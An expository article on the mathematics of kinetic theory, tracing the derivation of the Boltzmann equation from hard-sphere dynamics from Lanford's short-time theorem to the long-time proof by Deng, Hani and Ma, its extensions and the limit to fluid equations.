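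He made this replacement only for pairs that are about to collide. Two balls that have just collided are generally not independent, because the collision determined both their velocities. The collision rule lets one write the exact equation for f entirely in terms of pairs about to collide or entirely in terms of pairs that have just collided, and both forms are equally valid in mechanics. But using the product for pairs that have just collided gives Boltzmann's equation with the sign of the right-hand side reversed. *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020), a study of the foundations of Boltzmann's theory, calls this the "anti-Boltzmann equation".

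### Loschmidt's objection

Boltzmann used his equation to prove that the quantity H = ∫∫ f log f dx dv never increases. This is the H-theorem, and −H is his entropy. The proof takes the rate at which collisions change H, then averages it over exchanging the two partners and over exchanging each collision with its reverse. Neither exchange alters the integral, and the result is

dH/dt = −(α/4) ∫∫∫∫ [a − b] log(a/b) ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁ dv dx,

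where a = f(v′) f(v₁′) and b = f(v) f(v₁). The factors a − b and log(a/b) always have the same sign, so H can only fall or stay put. It stops falling for good at equilibrium, when the gas is uniform and its velocities have the bell-shaped distribution called a Maxwellian.

In 1876 the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if every velocity in a gas is reversed after its entropy has grown, the molecules retrace their paths and the entropy falls back to its starting value. Boltzmann's equation predicts instead that the entropy keeps growing. The reversal itself does not change the entropy, because entropy does not depend on which way the molecules are moving. Since the molecules obey mechanics, Boltzmann's equation must be wrong about the reversed gas.

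So the equation cannot hold for every starting state, and at best it holds for nearly all of them. Defining "nearly all" requires a probability on the states of the whole gas. According to Dekkers and Landsman's *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025), Boltzmann had no such probability in 1872, when f described the distribution of molecules in one particular gas. He introduced one in 1877 by treating all detailed states as equally probable, but that paper did not follow how the distribution changes over time. Lanford combined the two ideas a century later.

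### Grad's limit

The equation cannot be exact for a finite number of balls either, because the balls are N separate points in the space of positions and velocities, while f is a smooth density. Boltzmann did not know that his equation could hold exactly only in a limit. Harold Grad worked out the right limit in 1958.

Consider a ball that moves at speed v through a three-dimensional box of side 1, and pretend for the moment that the others stand still. Two balls touch when their centres are ε apart. In a time t the moving ball therefore hits every ball whose centre lies in a tube of radius ε and length vt around its path. The tube has volume πε²vt, and the box contains N balls, so the expected number of collisions is about

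N π ε² v t.

If Nε² goes to 0 as N grows, the gas changes only by drifting, and if it goes to infinity, the right-hand side of the Boltzmann equation becomes infinite. So Nε² has to stay fixed while N goes to infinity and ε goes to 0. This is called the Boltzmann–Grad limit. In d dimensions, the cross-section of the tube each particle sweeps out is proportional to ε^(d−1), so the limit keeps the collision rate α = Nε^(d−1) fixed.

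The balls fill a smaller and smaller part of the box in this limit. A ball has volume πε³/6, so the volume fraction is

N π ε³/6 = (π/6) α ε,

which goes to 0 along with ε. The gas becomes infinitely dilute, although each ball goes on colliding as often as before. Suppose that α = 1 and there are 10¹² balls. Each has a diameter of a millionth of the side of the box, and neighbours are typically 100 diameters apart. A ball crosses about a quarter of the box between collisions, and all the balls together fill about half a millionth of it. Had we fixed the volume fraction instead, as one would for a liquid, the number of collisions per unit of time would have grown like 1/ε.

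By the ideal gas law, air at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre. The molecules are about 0.37 nanometres in diameter and fill somewhat less than a thousandth of the space. The standard formula for the mean free path, 1/(√2 π n ε²) for n molecules of diameter ε per unit volume, gives about 70 nanometres. (The √2 corrects for the motion of the other molecules.) At an average speed of some 460 metres per second, the mean free time is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

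*Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, the survey by Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), gives different values in a footnote, with a mean free time of order 10⁻⁹ seconds and a mean free path of order 10⁻⁵ metres. These imply a molecular speed of about 10 kilometres per second, roughly twenty times too fast, so the footnote is probably mistaken, though the mathematics does not depend on it.

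### What Lanford proved

Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2016), in *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit*, state Lanford's theorem with the following hypotheses:

1. N hard spheres of diameter ε move in a box of side 1, in two or more dimensions. A ball that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite face. The collision rate Nε^(d−1) equals 1.
2. One draws the starting position and velocity of each ball at random from the same continuous density f₀, independently of the others, and discards any draw in which two balls overlap.
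3. The density f₀ falls off at high speeds at least as fast as a bell curve, so that f₀(x, v) ≤ C exp(−β|v|²/2) for some positive numbers C and β.

Then there is a time t* > 0 such that, for every t up to t*, the probability density for the position and velocity of one ball at time t converges, as N goes to infinity, to the solution of the Boltzmann equation that starts from f₀. The time t* depends only on C, β and the dimension.

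The balls are only nearly independent at the start, because they cannot overlap, but this slight dependence disappears in the limit. After time 0 they move by mechanics alone, so all the randomness is in how they start. Boltzmann had to assume molecular chaos at every moment, whereas Lanford assumed independence only at the start and proved that, at any time up to t*, the joint density of any fixed number of balls converges to the product of their separate densities. Mathematicians call this the propagation of chaos.

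The theorem is about the probabilities for one ball, but the same calculation as for coins extends it to a single gas. The share of balls in some region of positions and velocities is an average of N quantities, each 1 or 0. Because pairs of balls are nearly independent, this average is very likely to be close to its expected value. Bodineau and colleagues therefore describe Lanford's result as a law of large numbers. *Probability as typicality*, an essay on Boltzmann's use of probability, also argues that the equation describes the "vast majority" of starting states and not merely an average over them.

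A statement about most starting states does not identify which ones behave well, so Dekkers and Landsman propose a test based on algorithmic randomness, a theory that defines when an individual sequence is random. For coin tosses, the strong law of large numbers has exceptions with total probability 0, but every algorithmically random sequence obeys it. They make this approach work for two toy models of a gas, but concede that the full Boltzmann equation is currently too complicated for it.

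### The chain of equations

The proof starts from the difficulty that Boltzmann avoided with his assumption. The velocity of a ball changes when it hits another, so the rate of change of f₁, the density for one ball, depends on the joint density f₂ of two. The rate of change of f₂ depends on f₃, since a third ball may hit either of the two. The chain goes on up to all N balls:

∂f_k/∂t + (drift of k balls) = (collisions with one more ball, computed from f_{k+1}).

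Physicists call this chain of equations the BBGKY hierarchy, after the initials of its five developers. Boltzmann stopped at the first equation by setting f₂ equal to a product. Lanford kept the whole chain and solved it by repeated substitution. He wrote f₁ at time t as its starting value, carried along by the drift, plus an integral over earlier times that involves f₂, then expanded f₂ in the same way, and so on. The result is a sum in which the term with s collisions depends only on the starting density of s + 1 balls, which is known.

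Each term can be pictured geometrically. Take a ball with a given position and velocity at time t, and follow it backwards in time. At some earlier time, place a second ball in contact with it, at any angle and with any velocity. If the two are moving apart, they have just collided, and the collision rule gives their velocities before the collision. Follow both balls further back, add a third in contact with either of them, and continue in this way until time 0. The starting density gives a weight to the positions and velocities reached at time 0. Add up these weights over all times, angles, velocities and choices of which ball to attach each new one to.

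These collision histories are aids to calculation and generally differ from the paths the balls take in the gas. The branching diagram that shows which ball joined which is called a collision tree.

The Boltzmann equation has the same kind of expansion, with the same trees, if one starts from a product of densities. Its balls have no size, so each new one appears at the same point as the ball it joins, and balls already in the history never meet again. For hard spheres, each new ball appears at a distance ε from its partner, which shifts the history by an amount that vanishes in the limit. But two hard spheres already in the history may collide again on the way back to time 0. Such a recollision changes their velocities and sends the two versions of the history in different directions, so the proof depends on recollisions being rare.

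Recollisions are rare because they can involve only the few balls already in the history. For one ball to hit a particular other ball within a given time, the second ball's centre must lie in a tube whose volume is proportional to ε^(d−1), which is about 1/N when α = 1. Ordinary collisions still happen at a steady rate because there are N possible partners. But a history of n balls has fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance of a recollision is at most of the order of n²/N. For ten balls in a gas of 10¹², this is less than one in a billion.

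Histories with very fast balls, or with two collisions so close together that a new ball has had no time to move away, need separate treatment but contribute little. Lanford's successors completed the details over several decades. The same reasoning explains why independence lasts. Two balls can become dependent only if their histories are connected, and Bodineau and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the resulting total difference between f₂ and the product of the separate densities is of order 1/N.

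### Why the proof works only for short times

At any time t, each term of the sum for hard spheres converges to the matching term for the Boltzmann equation. But the number of terms grows with N, so proving that the whole sum converges also requires a bound that makes the late terms negligible for every N at once.

Deriving the bound starts with counting the trees with s collisions. The first new ball can join only the original one, the second can join either of two, the third any of three, and so on, which makes 1 × 2 × … × s = s! trees. The collisions must occur in order within time t, and the volume of all ordered lists of s times is tˢ/s!. The factorials cancel, leaving a term of order (Kt)ˢ, where the constant K depends on C and β. The sum 1 + Kt + (Kt)² + … is finite only if t is less than 1/K.

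Bodineau and colleagues compare the method, with some exaggeration, to solving the equation

df/dt = f².

The equation df/dt = f² with initial value f₀ has the solution f₀/(1 − f₀t), or f₀ + f₀²t + f₀³t² + … as a series, which becomes infinite at t = 1/f₀. The right-hand side of the Boltzmann equation is also quadratic in f, but there the loss partly cancels the gain. The bound ignores this cancellation because it adds the sizes of the gain and the loss, so the gas is treated as if it could blow up like the solution of df/dt = f².

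A small change to the example shows that the series can fail to converge even when nothing goes wrong in the gas. The equation df/dt = −f², which has only a loss term, has the solution f₀/(1 + f₀t), which decreases forever. Its series, f₀ − f₀²t + f₀³t² − …, also fails to converge once t reaches 1/f₀.

*Probability as typicality* puts Lanford's time at about the time a ball takes to travel one-fifth of a mean free path. For air this would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, during which roughly four in five molecules have no collision. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation* (2016), another review of such proofs, observes that this is still long enough for H to decrease. So the theorem already raises the puzzle of irreversibility, but it holds for much too short a time to follow a gas to equilibrium or to reach the equations of fluids.

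Restarting the theorem at time t* gains nothing overall, as Bodineau and colleagues explain in a 2016 paper. Independence is still good enough for a restart, but the bound on high speeds has worsened, because the proof guarantees only half the original β at time t*. Each restart would begin from a weaker bound and cover a shorter interval.

Mathematicians can prove that the Boltzmann equation has a solution for all time if the gas starts near equilibrium or is the same everywhere. For general starting states, Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions constructed weak solutions for all time in 1989, but nobody knows whether these are unique. A natural goal was therefore to justify the equation for as long as it has a smooth solution. Before 2024, mathematicians had justified it beyond Lanford's time only in special cases, such as a gas so thin that it is almost a vacuum, or a single marked ball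 in a gas at equilibrium. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma then achieved the general goal.

### What happens to Loschmidt's objection

Suppose the balls start out independent at time 0, and we reverse all their velocities at some time τ before t*. The balls go back the way they came, and H rises. Lanford's theorem cannot apply to the reversed gas, because it would require H to fall.

The theorem does not apply because the reversed gas violates its hypothesis for a small set of pairs of balls. At time τ the joint density of two balls is close to a product except for pairs that have recently collided. These are only about one in N of all pairs, so they have no effect on any ordinary measurement. They also have no effect on the forward motion, because they are flying apart. Reversing the velocities turns them into the pairs that are about to collide, and those pairs determine how f changes next.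 Grad identified this exceptional set in 1958.

The 2016 paper turns the argument into an exact condition. For times after the start, the theorem requires independence except on the set of pairs that would meet if run backwards. For times before the start, the exception is the set of pairs that would meet if run forwards. The paper also gives an example of how much such a small set can matter. It draws the balls independently but discards every draw in which any two would collide within a short time δ. Nothing collides until δ, so until then the density simply drifts and does not follow the Boltzmann equation. Yet for any two positions and velocities fixed in advance, the joint density still converges to a product, so independence in this everyday sense is too weak to produce the equation.

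Lanford's theorem therefore answers Loschmidt. Reversible mechanics and an irreversible equation are compatible, because the starting states that disobey the equation have a probability that goes to 0. (To conclude that a real gas is not in one of them, we need Cournot's principle once more.)

The derivation of the Boltzmann equation does not explain why entropy grows towards the future and not towards the past. If we start with the same independent balls at time 0 and follow them backwards, the same proof, reflected in time, gives the Boltzmann equation with the sign of the collision term reversed. Entropy is therefore lowest at time 0 and rises in both directions. Grad wrote that "there is no time's arrow", in a passage that Dekkers and Landsman quote.

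Philosophers of physics have argued about which step of the derivation brings in the irreversibility. Uffink and Valente (2015) examined the candidates and concluded that "there is no time-asymmetric ingredient at all". Ardourel (2016), in *Irreversibility in the derivation of the Boltzmann equation*, replied that there are two. The first is the Boltzmann–Grad limit, which can turn time-symmetric equations into time-asymmetric ones, and the second is the choice to describe collisions by incoming rather than outgoing pairs. According to *In Praise of Clausius Entropy*, Lanford thought that a compelling argument for irreversibility had to rely on some version of Boltzmann's H-theorem.

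Uffink and Valente seem to have the better argument about incoming pairs. As the 2016 paper explains, one has to use incoming pairs when moving forwards from time 0 and outgoing pairs when moving backwards. The choice depends only on the direction in which one moves from time 0, so it requires no further assumption. Ardourel's argument about the limit is stronger. For a finite number of balls, one can always recover the past from the present. But in the limit, the pairs that have recently collided occupy a set of volume zero, and the information needed to recover the past is lost.

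Dekkers and Landsman think much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions, how an irreversible equation can follow from reversible laws and why time has a direction. They also think it is a mistake to look for a single cause, because the equation needs four things together: a description by f instead of by individual balls, balls that are independent at the start, the Boltzmann–Grad limit, and the hard-sphere dynamics.

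Justifying the assumption that the molecules start out independent has been called a major open problem. Nobody chose the starting positions and velocities of the molecules in a bottle of gas at random, and the molecules had been colliding long before the moment we choose to call time 0. The one-sided condition in the 2016 paper helps somewhat, since it allows dependence between molecules that have just collided, but it still requires all other pairs to be nearly independent. Some philosophers trace the direction of time to a "past hypothesis", according to which the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Dekkers and Landsman argue that this has little or nothing to do with why the molecules of a gas should be independent.

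## How did Deng, Hani and Ma extend the proof to long times?

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, proved that a hard-sphere gas follows the Boltzmann equation for as long as the equation has a smooth solution, whereas Lanford's theorem covers only a fraction of the mean free time. Their proof divides time into short layers and, at the end of each, separates the spheres that still behave independently from those that have become correlated. Most of the proof's roughly 190 pages show that the correlated spheres are too rare to matter.

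### The theorem

The theorem holds in any dimension d of two or more, under four assumptions:

1. Balls of diameter ε move in unbounded space. Their number is random and averages about 1/ε^(d−1), so the collision rate is about 1.
2. The balls start out independent, as in Lanford's theorem, each with density f₀.
3. Both f₀ and its slope in space fall off at high speeds at least as fast as a bell curve. They also fall off far away, quickly enough that their largest values in all the unit cubes of space add up to a finite number.
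4. The Boltzmann equation has a solution f that starts from f₀ and lasts at least until time T. Throughout that time f stays below A exp(−2β|v|²) for some fixed A and β.

Let z stand for the position and velocity of one ball, and f_s for the joint density of s balls. If ε is small enough, then at every time t up to T, and for every s up to |log ε|,

∫ |f_s(t, z₁, …, z_s) − f(t, z₁) ⋯ f(t, z_s)| dz₁ ⋯ dz_s ≤ ε^θ.

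For s = 1, the density of a single ball is close to the Boltzmann solution. For larger s, the joint density of s balls is close to a product of Boltzmann solutions, with the product set to 0 where two balls would overlap. This is the propagation of chaos, and it now holds for as long as the Boltzmann solution exists. Lanford's convergence was uniform over positions and velocities, whereas this convergence holds on average over them.

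The number of balls is random only for convenience. Deng, Hani and Ma state that the theorem also holds for a fixed number, but that the proof is much longer.

The fourth assumption is the important one. T can be any time before the solution breaks down, or any time at all if it never does. The theorem does not show that a solution exists, which is a separate and largely open problem about the Boltzmann equation. But it no longer matters how the solution is found. Bodineau and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that the proof uses the existence of a regular solution and no other cancellation in the equation.

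The error bound is explicit but very weak. Its exponent is θ = 3^(−d−8)/2, which is 1/354,294 in three dimensions, so ε would have to be smaller than 10^(−106,000) for the bound to fall below 1/2. Deng, Hani and Ma chose this exponent for convenience, and expect that a refined proof would give an error of almost order ε for a single ball. If the solution lasts forever and stays bounded, T may grow as ε shrinks, but only about as fast as log|log ε|, which is about 3 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. They ask whether T could reach |log ε|, which is about 23 for the same ε.

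### Short layers

The equation df/dt = −f² from the previous section shows why it helps to divide time into short steps. If f starts at 1, its series stops converging at t = 1. But if we start a new series at t = 1/2, where f = 2/3, it converges for another 3/2 units of time. If we know that the solution never exceeds some number A, we can reach any later time by taking steps shorter than 1/A.

Deng, Hani and Ma divide the time up to T into layers of length τ, short enough that the series for the Boltzmann solution converges throughout each layer. The number of layers depends on T and on the bounds in the assumptions, but not on ε.

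Short layers also keep clusters small, where a cluster is a group of balls linked by a chain of collisions within one layer. If τ is well below the mean free time, a typical cluster has only a few balls, and a few clusters have about log N. Bodineau and colleagues cite numerical and formal work suggesting that a giant cluster forms once τ is about one mean free time. A giant cluster also forms in a random network when its points have more than one link each on average.

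This solves the problem for the Boltzmann equation but not for the balls. Lanford's argument requires the balls to be independent at the start, and they no longer are when the second layer begins.

### Correlations between layers

The authors measure the departure from independence with correction terms, which mathematicians call cumulants. For two balls the joint density is

f₂(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) f₁(z₂) + E₂(z₁, z₂),

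so E₂ is whatever the product misses. For three balls there is a product of three densities, then three terms in which two balls are correlated and the third is independent, and finally a term E₃ for correlations that involve all three. Larger groups follow the same pattern. If H is a group of balls, E_H comes from histories in which collisions link each ball in H to at least one other. The aim is to prove that at the end of every layer the integral of |E_H| is at most ε^(α|H|), where |H| is the number of balls in the group and α is a positive constant.

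An obvious way to extend the proof layer by layer is to show that correlations that are small at the start of a layer are still small, in the same sense, at the end. Mario Pulvirenti and Sergio Simonella proved a weaker result in 2017. It assumes that the correlations are small at every position and velocity but concludes only that they are small on average, so it cannot be applied a second time.

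Deng and colleagues use Loschmidt's objection to show that no better way of measuring the size of the correlations would help. Suppose that whenever the correlations were small at the start of a layer, the gas followed the Boltzmann equation through the layer and the correlations were still small, by the same measure, at the end. Any natural measure stays the same when we reverse all the velocities, so we could reverse the gas at time τ and apply the result to it. The reversed gas would then have to keep following the Boltzmann equation, but it retraces its path to the starting state instead.

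So the proof has to track the origin of the correlations from one layer to the next, as well as their size. It starts with a correlated group at the end of a layer and traces the balls in its clusters back to the start of that layer. For balls that were independent at that point, the calculation stops, because their density is already close to the Boltzmann solution. For balls that were correlated with one another, it continues back through another layer, and if necessary to time 0.

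This selective expansion avoids the divergence that limited Lanford's proof to short times, because it follows the independent balls through only a single layer. The correlated balls have long histories, but each correlation contributes a power of ε that more than offsets the growth from the added length.

The proof must still show that the density of the independent balls stays close to the Boltzmann solution. In each layer, the new error comes from the error left over from the layer before and from the distance ε between the centres of colliding balls. The Boltzmann equation ignores this distance, which contributes an error of about ε times the slope of f in space. This is why the assumptions include a bound on the slope.

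The comparison with f also keeps the bound on high speeds from worsening too much, the problem that had blocked attempts to restart Lanford's theorem. By assumption, f keeps its bell-curve bound until T. The exponent in the bound for the balls worsens slightly in each layer, but by no more than a tenth in total.

### Molecules

To bound the correlations, Deng, Hani and Ma turn each collision history into a diagram called a molecule. Each collision is a point, or atom, and each line between atoms is one ball's path from one collision to the next. The diagram also shows the order of each ball's collisions and the layer in which each collision falls, but not the positions, velocities or exact times.

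Some atoms are overlaps, which are fictitious collisions at which the balls pass straight through each other. They arise when the proof removes a dependence between clusters. By definition, two clusters in the same layer never meet, so the presence of one rules out some paths for the other, which makes them slightly dependent. Deng, Hani and Ma remove this dependence by writing the condition "these clusters do not meet" as 1 minus the condition "they meet" and multiplying out. The result is a sum over independent clusters that may overlap. Its terms have plus and minus signs, and most of the terms cancel by an argument that Penrose published in 1967.

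Molecules could still be arbitrarily large, so Deng, Hani and Ma change the dynamics slightly. They let two balls pass through each other whenever their collision would create a cluster with more balls than a certain power of |log ε|, or with more than a fixed number Γ of recollisions. They prove separately that this change hardly ever makes a difference.

The rest of the proof weighs the number of molecules against the probability of each. Let m be the number of atoms and ρ the number of independent cycles, meaning closed loops in the diagram. A cycle is the mark of a recollision, because balls can only close a loop if some of them were already connected. Every atom has at most four lines, two coming in and two going out, and the number of such diagrams is at most

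Cᵐ mᵖ, with p = ρ,

for some constant C. Since m is at most a power of |log ε|, each extra cycle multiplies the number of diagrams by no more than a power of |log ε|. The authors prove that each extra cycle also multiplies the probability of a single diagram by a fixed positive power of ε. As ε shrinks, any power of ε beats any power of |log ε|, so diagrams with many cycles contribute less and less in total. Each atom brings a small factor as well, because a collision is unlikely within a layer as short as τ, and this pays for the factor Cᵐ.

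### One recollision

The hard part is proving that every cycle contributes a power of ε. The probability of a molecule is an integral over the positions and velocities on all its lines and the times of all its atoms, subject to the collision rule at each atom. Deng, Hani and Ma can do the integrals in any order, and they choose the order by cutting the molecule into pieces. To cut off a piece, they hold the variables in the rest of the molecule fixed and integrate over those in the piece. Each piece has one or two atoms and is named for the number of lines at each atom that are still free.

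| Piece | What is already known | Factor it brings |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | Two of the four lines at the collision | About 1 |
| {3} | One line | About 1 |
| {33} | One line at each of two linked collisions | A small power of ε |
| {4} | Nothing | 1/ε^(d−1), a loss |

The {3} is an ordinary collision in which one ball's path is known, and there are enough possible partners to make up for the small chance of hitting each one. The {4} is bad because neither path is known, so the calculation gains nothing from the requirement that the two balls meet.

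In the smallest example of a recollision with three balls, ball 1 hits ball 2, which then hits ball 3 and bounces back into ball 1. Call these collisions a, b and c, in order of time. The molecule is a triangle with one cycle, since ball 1 links a to c, and ball 2 links a to b and b to c. Ball 3 takes part only in b, so it adds no edge. We want to know how much this pattern contributes to the density of ball 1.

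The first step is to integrate over the variables at a and b while holding those at c fixed. The variables at c determine how balls 1 and 2 were moving just before they collided there, so ball 1's line at a and ball 2's line at b are known. Ball 2's path from a to b links the two atoms, so together they form a {33}.

We can see why it brings a small factor by following ball 2 backwards from c. At b, ball 2 collided with ball 3. The time and angle of that collision and the velocity of ball 3 are all free, and together they determine where ball 2 came from. But ball 2 must have come from a collision with ball 1, whose path we already know. Seen from b, ball 1 is a target about ε wide, so only a small share of the possible angles and velocities lead back to it.

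If the collisions are well apart, that share is about ε^(d−1), by the tube argument of the previous section. The proof needs only a much weaker bound, a factor of ε^υ with υ = 3^(−d−1), which is ε^(1/81) in three dimensions. Sometimes a recollision is quite likely, for instance when all three balls start close together, and Deng, Hani and Ma estimate such cases differently.

The last integral is over the variables at c. No line is known there, so c is a {4} and costs a factor 1/ε^(d−1). The formula for a group H starts with a factor ε^(d−1) for each ball in the group, and our group is ball 1 alone, so the two cancel. The triangle therefore contributes at most about ε^υ, as it should for one cycle. For a general molecule, the authors need a way of cutting such that

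υ × (number of {33}s) + (d − 1) × (|H| − number of {4}s) ≥ cρ

for some positive constant c. In the triangle the left-hand side is υ × 1 + (d − 1) × (1 − 1) = υ.

### Many recollisions

The order of cutting matters a great deal when there are many cycles. Suppose the same three balls keep recolliding, which makes a chain of cycles. We can cut out one {33} from the first cycle, but after that the known lines at each collision determine the lines at the next, so every remaining piece is a {2} and brings no gain. A chain of ten cycles therefore yields only one factor of ε^υ.

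Each cluster has at most Γ recollisions, so at most Γ cycles within one layer have to share one small factor. Since Γ doesn't depend on ε, each cycle's share of ε^(υ/Γ) is still a power of ε.

No such limit applies to cycles that run across layers. Bodineau and colleagues give the example of a ladder. A chain of collisions in one layer forms the upper side, a chain in another layer forms the lower side, and balls that pass between the layers are the rungs. Removing the atoms in the right order, starting at one end, yields a {33} for every rung. A different order may yield only one for the whole ladder.

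The authors' answer is an algorithm that finds a good order for any molecule. It first picks the two layers across which most of the cycles form, and breaks up the molecule until its part in each of these layers is a tree. What happens next depends on how the two trees are linked:

- If many atoms in the upper tree have two lines each to the lower tree, the algorithm cuts up the lower tree first. Each of those atoms then turns up as part of a {33}.
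- If the linking atoms have one line each to the lower tree and sit together in a few groups, it works through these groups from the bottom and takes a {33} from the lower tree whenever one appears.
- If the linking atoms have one line each but are scattered over many separate groups, it removes the lower tree and finds the {33}s in the upper one.

In each case the number of {33}s is at least a fixed share of ρ, and the {4}s are too few to cancel the gain. The full version takes up much of the paper because real molecules also contain overlaps, recollisions within layers and configurations in which a recollision is likely. Deng and colleagues call the cutting algorithm a major novelty, and according to the 2026 survey, the analysis of recollisions is the paper's main achievement.

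The remaining case is the clusters in which Deng, Hani and Ma switched off a collision because it would have exceeded the allowed number of recollisions. Here they use a theorem that Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko published in 1998. It shows that q hard balls in unbounded space can only ever collide with one another a limited number of times. The limit depends only on q and the dimension, and is of the order of q to the power q². If a cluster has had more collisions than its q balls can have among themselves, another ball must have been involved, and they can use the new freedom in its path to find a {33}.

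### From waves to open space to a box

Deng and Hani had already solved a similar problem for waves. When many weak waves interact, as on the surface of the sea, a wave kinetic equation can describe how their energy spreads among wavelengths. Rudolf Peierls wrote the first such equation in 1929, for vibrations in crystals, and Klaus Hasselmann's version from the early 1960s led to modern ocean wave forecasting. The equation Deng and Hani studied looks like Boltzmann's, but with products of three densities instead of two.

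Deng and Hani first derived this equation for short times from a standard model of interacting waves, the cubic nonlinear Schrödinger equation. In 2023 they extended the derivation to the full lifespan of the solution. With Ma, they then adapted the framework of this long-time proof to hard balls. The layers, cumulants and diagrams all have counterparts in the wave proof, where Deng and Hani had also noticed that a collision followed by a recollision is the basic unit of gain.

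The wave proof is harder than the particle proof in one respect, because the series for waves converges only because its terms partly cancel. For particles, however, Deng, Hani and Ma had to devise the cutting algorithm. Bodineau and colleagues write that they do not know the details of the wave proof well enough to comment on it.

For particles, Deng, Hani and Ma first extended the proof in unbounded space. The periodic box of Lanford's theorem was harder because the 1998 theorem limiting the number of collisions fails there. If one ball hits a second, stationary ball head-on, the first stops and the second moves off, goes round the box and hits the first from behind. This can repeat forever, so the number of collisions has no limit that depends only on the number of balls.

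Deng, Hani and Ma treated the box in a 2025 preprint, using a new cutting algorithm for this part of the argument. They needed the box to derive the equations of fluids, because that derivation requires a density that stays above some minimum everywhere, and the theorem in unbounded space only covers a gas that thins out far away.

### How the proof was checked

*Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) lists the 2024 paper as due to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, so the 2024 paper has passed that journal's review. A Fields Medal followed in 2026.

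Bodineau, Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Simonella had worked on the same problem for about a decade, and were as well placed as anyone to find a mistake. In their survey, they retell the proof in their own terms, with references to its numbered propositions, and call the result a breakthrough. They thank "Nicolas Bourbaki", the collective name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, for a very thorough reading of their text. The survey is good evidence that experts follow and accept the argument, but it presents only "some of the key ideas" and leaves out some terms for simplicity, so it does not replace refereeing. The four were also not entirely outsiders. In the 2024 paper, Deng, Hani and Ma thank all of them for discussions, which with three of them included suggestions for revising the paper.

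Hani (2025), *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann and fluid equations*, is the abstract of a minicourse meant to describe the main ideas of the proof. Other mathematicians have started to build on the method, which tests it further because they have to examine its steps closely to adapt them.

### Other forces and other starting states

Real molecules are not hard balls, and in 2024 Deng, Hani and Ma thought their proof could be extended to short-range forces. Deng, Jiang and Wu did so in November 2026. In their model, two particles repel each other whenever their centres are less than ε apart, and the repulsion grows without limit as the centres approach. The force must also satisfy two technical conditions, one of which prevents it from weakening too gradually at the edge of its range. Their theorem has the same form as the one for hard balls, with an error of ε^θ in any dimension of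 two or more. Earlier proofs for such forces had covered short times or special cases.

Soft particles cause two difficulties that hard balls do not. First, no counterpart of the 1998 theorem is available even in unbounded space, so a few particles may interact very many times in a short period. The authors treat such an episode as a single object, called a box. They track how the particles enter and leave the box, where a cycle already provides a gain, rather than counting the collisions in between. Second, a collision now takes time, so a third particle can arrive before the first two have separated. The molecules therefore need atoms for collisions of three or more particles, and the authors switch off any collision that involves more than d + 1 particles or lasts too long.

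On 6 October 2026, shortly before Deng, Jiang and Wu finished, OpenAI released a series of mathematical preprints. Number 364, *The Boltzmann-Grad limit for stable radial potentials on regular kinetic intervals*, deals with nearly the same question. Deng, Jiang and Wu describe the differences as follows.

| | Deng, Jiang and Wu | OpenAI's preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Two or more | Three |
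| Forces | Repulsive only | Attraction allowed, if the force is "stable" |
| Groups of particles | Up to \|log ε\| | Any fixed number |
| Error | At most ε^θ | No rate |
| Method | Molecules, boxes and a cutting algorithm | An expansion over whole groups of interacting particles on a fine grid of times, with no molecules or cutting |

"Stable" means that N particles cannot lower their total energy by more than a fixed amount per particle, however they are arranged. Both proofs use the layers of Deng, Hani and Ma. Neither result contains the other, because OpenAI's covers forces with attractive parts, which real molecules have, while the second result gives a rate and works in every dimension.

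The comparison comes from a competing team. They write that OpenAI's preprint "proves" its theorem, but they do not report having checked the proof. They say their own project began in the autumn of 2025, a first draft was almost complete before OpenAI's release, and they did not use the preprint in their revisions. They also used AI systems, for limited help with elementary calculations and one lemma in the first draft, and later for language editing and checking proofs. They say they verified all the revisions made with this help.

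*Boltzmann Equation and Hard Sphere Gas with Singular Initial Data* (Qi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions about the starting state instead. Earlier proofs, including the long-time one, require a smooth f₀ below a bell curve. Qi allows starting densities with extremely sharp peaks. One example is two gas clouds flying towards each other, with almost all the balls in each cloud moving at the same velocity. The Boltzmann equation then has a unique solution for a time that does not shrink as the spread of velocities narrows. Under some extra conditions, a hard-sphere gas that starts in such a peaked state follows the equation, but again only for a short time.

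## Which fluid equations follow from the particles?

The compressible Euler equations and the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations both follow from colliding balls. Deng, Hani and Ma proved this in a March 2025 preprint, *Hilbert's sixth problem: derivation of fluid equations via Boltzmann's kinetic theory*, by joining their long-time theorem to older results that derive fluid equations from the Boltzmann equation. Mathematicians call that derivation the hydrodynamic limit, because the collision rate α goes to infinity and the gas begins to behave as a continuous fluid.

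### From the Boltzmann equation to the Euler equations

Collisions neither create nor destroy mass, momentum or energy. If we multiply the Boltzmann equation by 1, by v or by |v|²/2 and integrate over all velocities, the collision term therefore gives zero, and three conservation laws remain:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0
∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·∫ (v ⊗ v) f dv = 0
∂E/∂t + ∇·∫ v (|v|²/2) f dv = 0.

Here E = ∫ (|v|²/2) f dv is the energy density, and v ⊗ v is the matrix with entries vᵢvⱼ. The laws hold for every α, but we cannot solve them, because the second and third contain averages that depend on the shape of f, not only on ρ, u and the temperature T.

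Frequent collisions fix the shape. Write Q(f, f) for the collision integral and divide the Boltzmann equation by α:

Q(f, f) = (1/α) (∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf).

If f varies at a moderate rate, the right-hand side vanishes as α grows, so collisions must no longer change f. By the H-theorem, this happens only if f(v′) f(v₁′) = f(v) f(v₁) in every collision. Taking logarithms, log f(v) + log f(v₁) must be the same before and after. The only quantities that every collision conserves in this way are combinations of 1, v and |v|², so log f is a quadratic function of v, and f is a bell curve:

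M = ρ / (2πT)^(d/2) × exp(−|v − u|²/(2T)).

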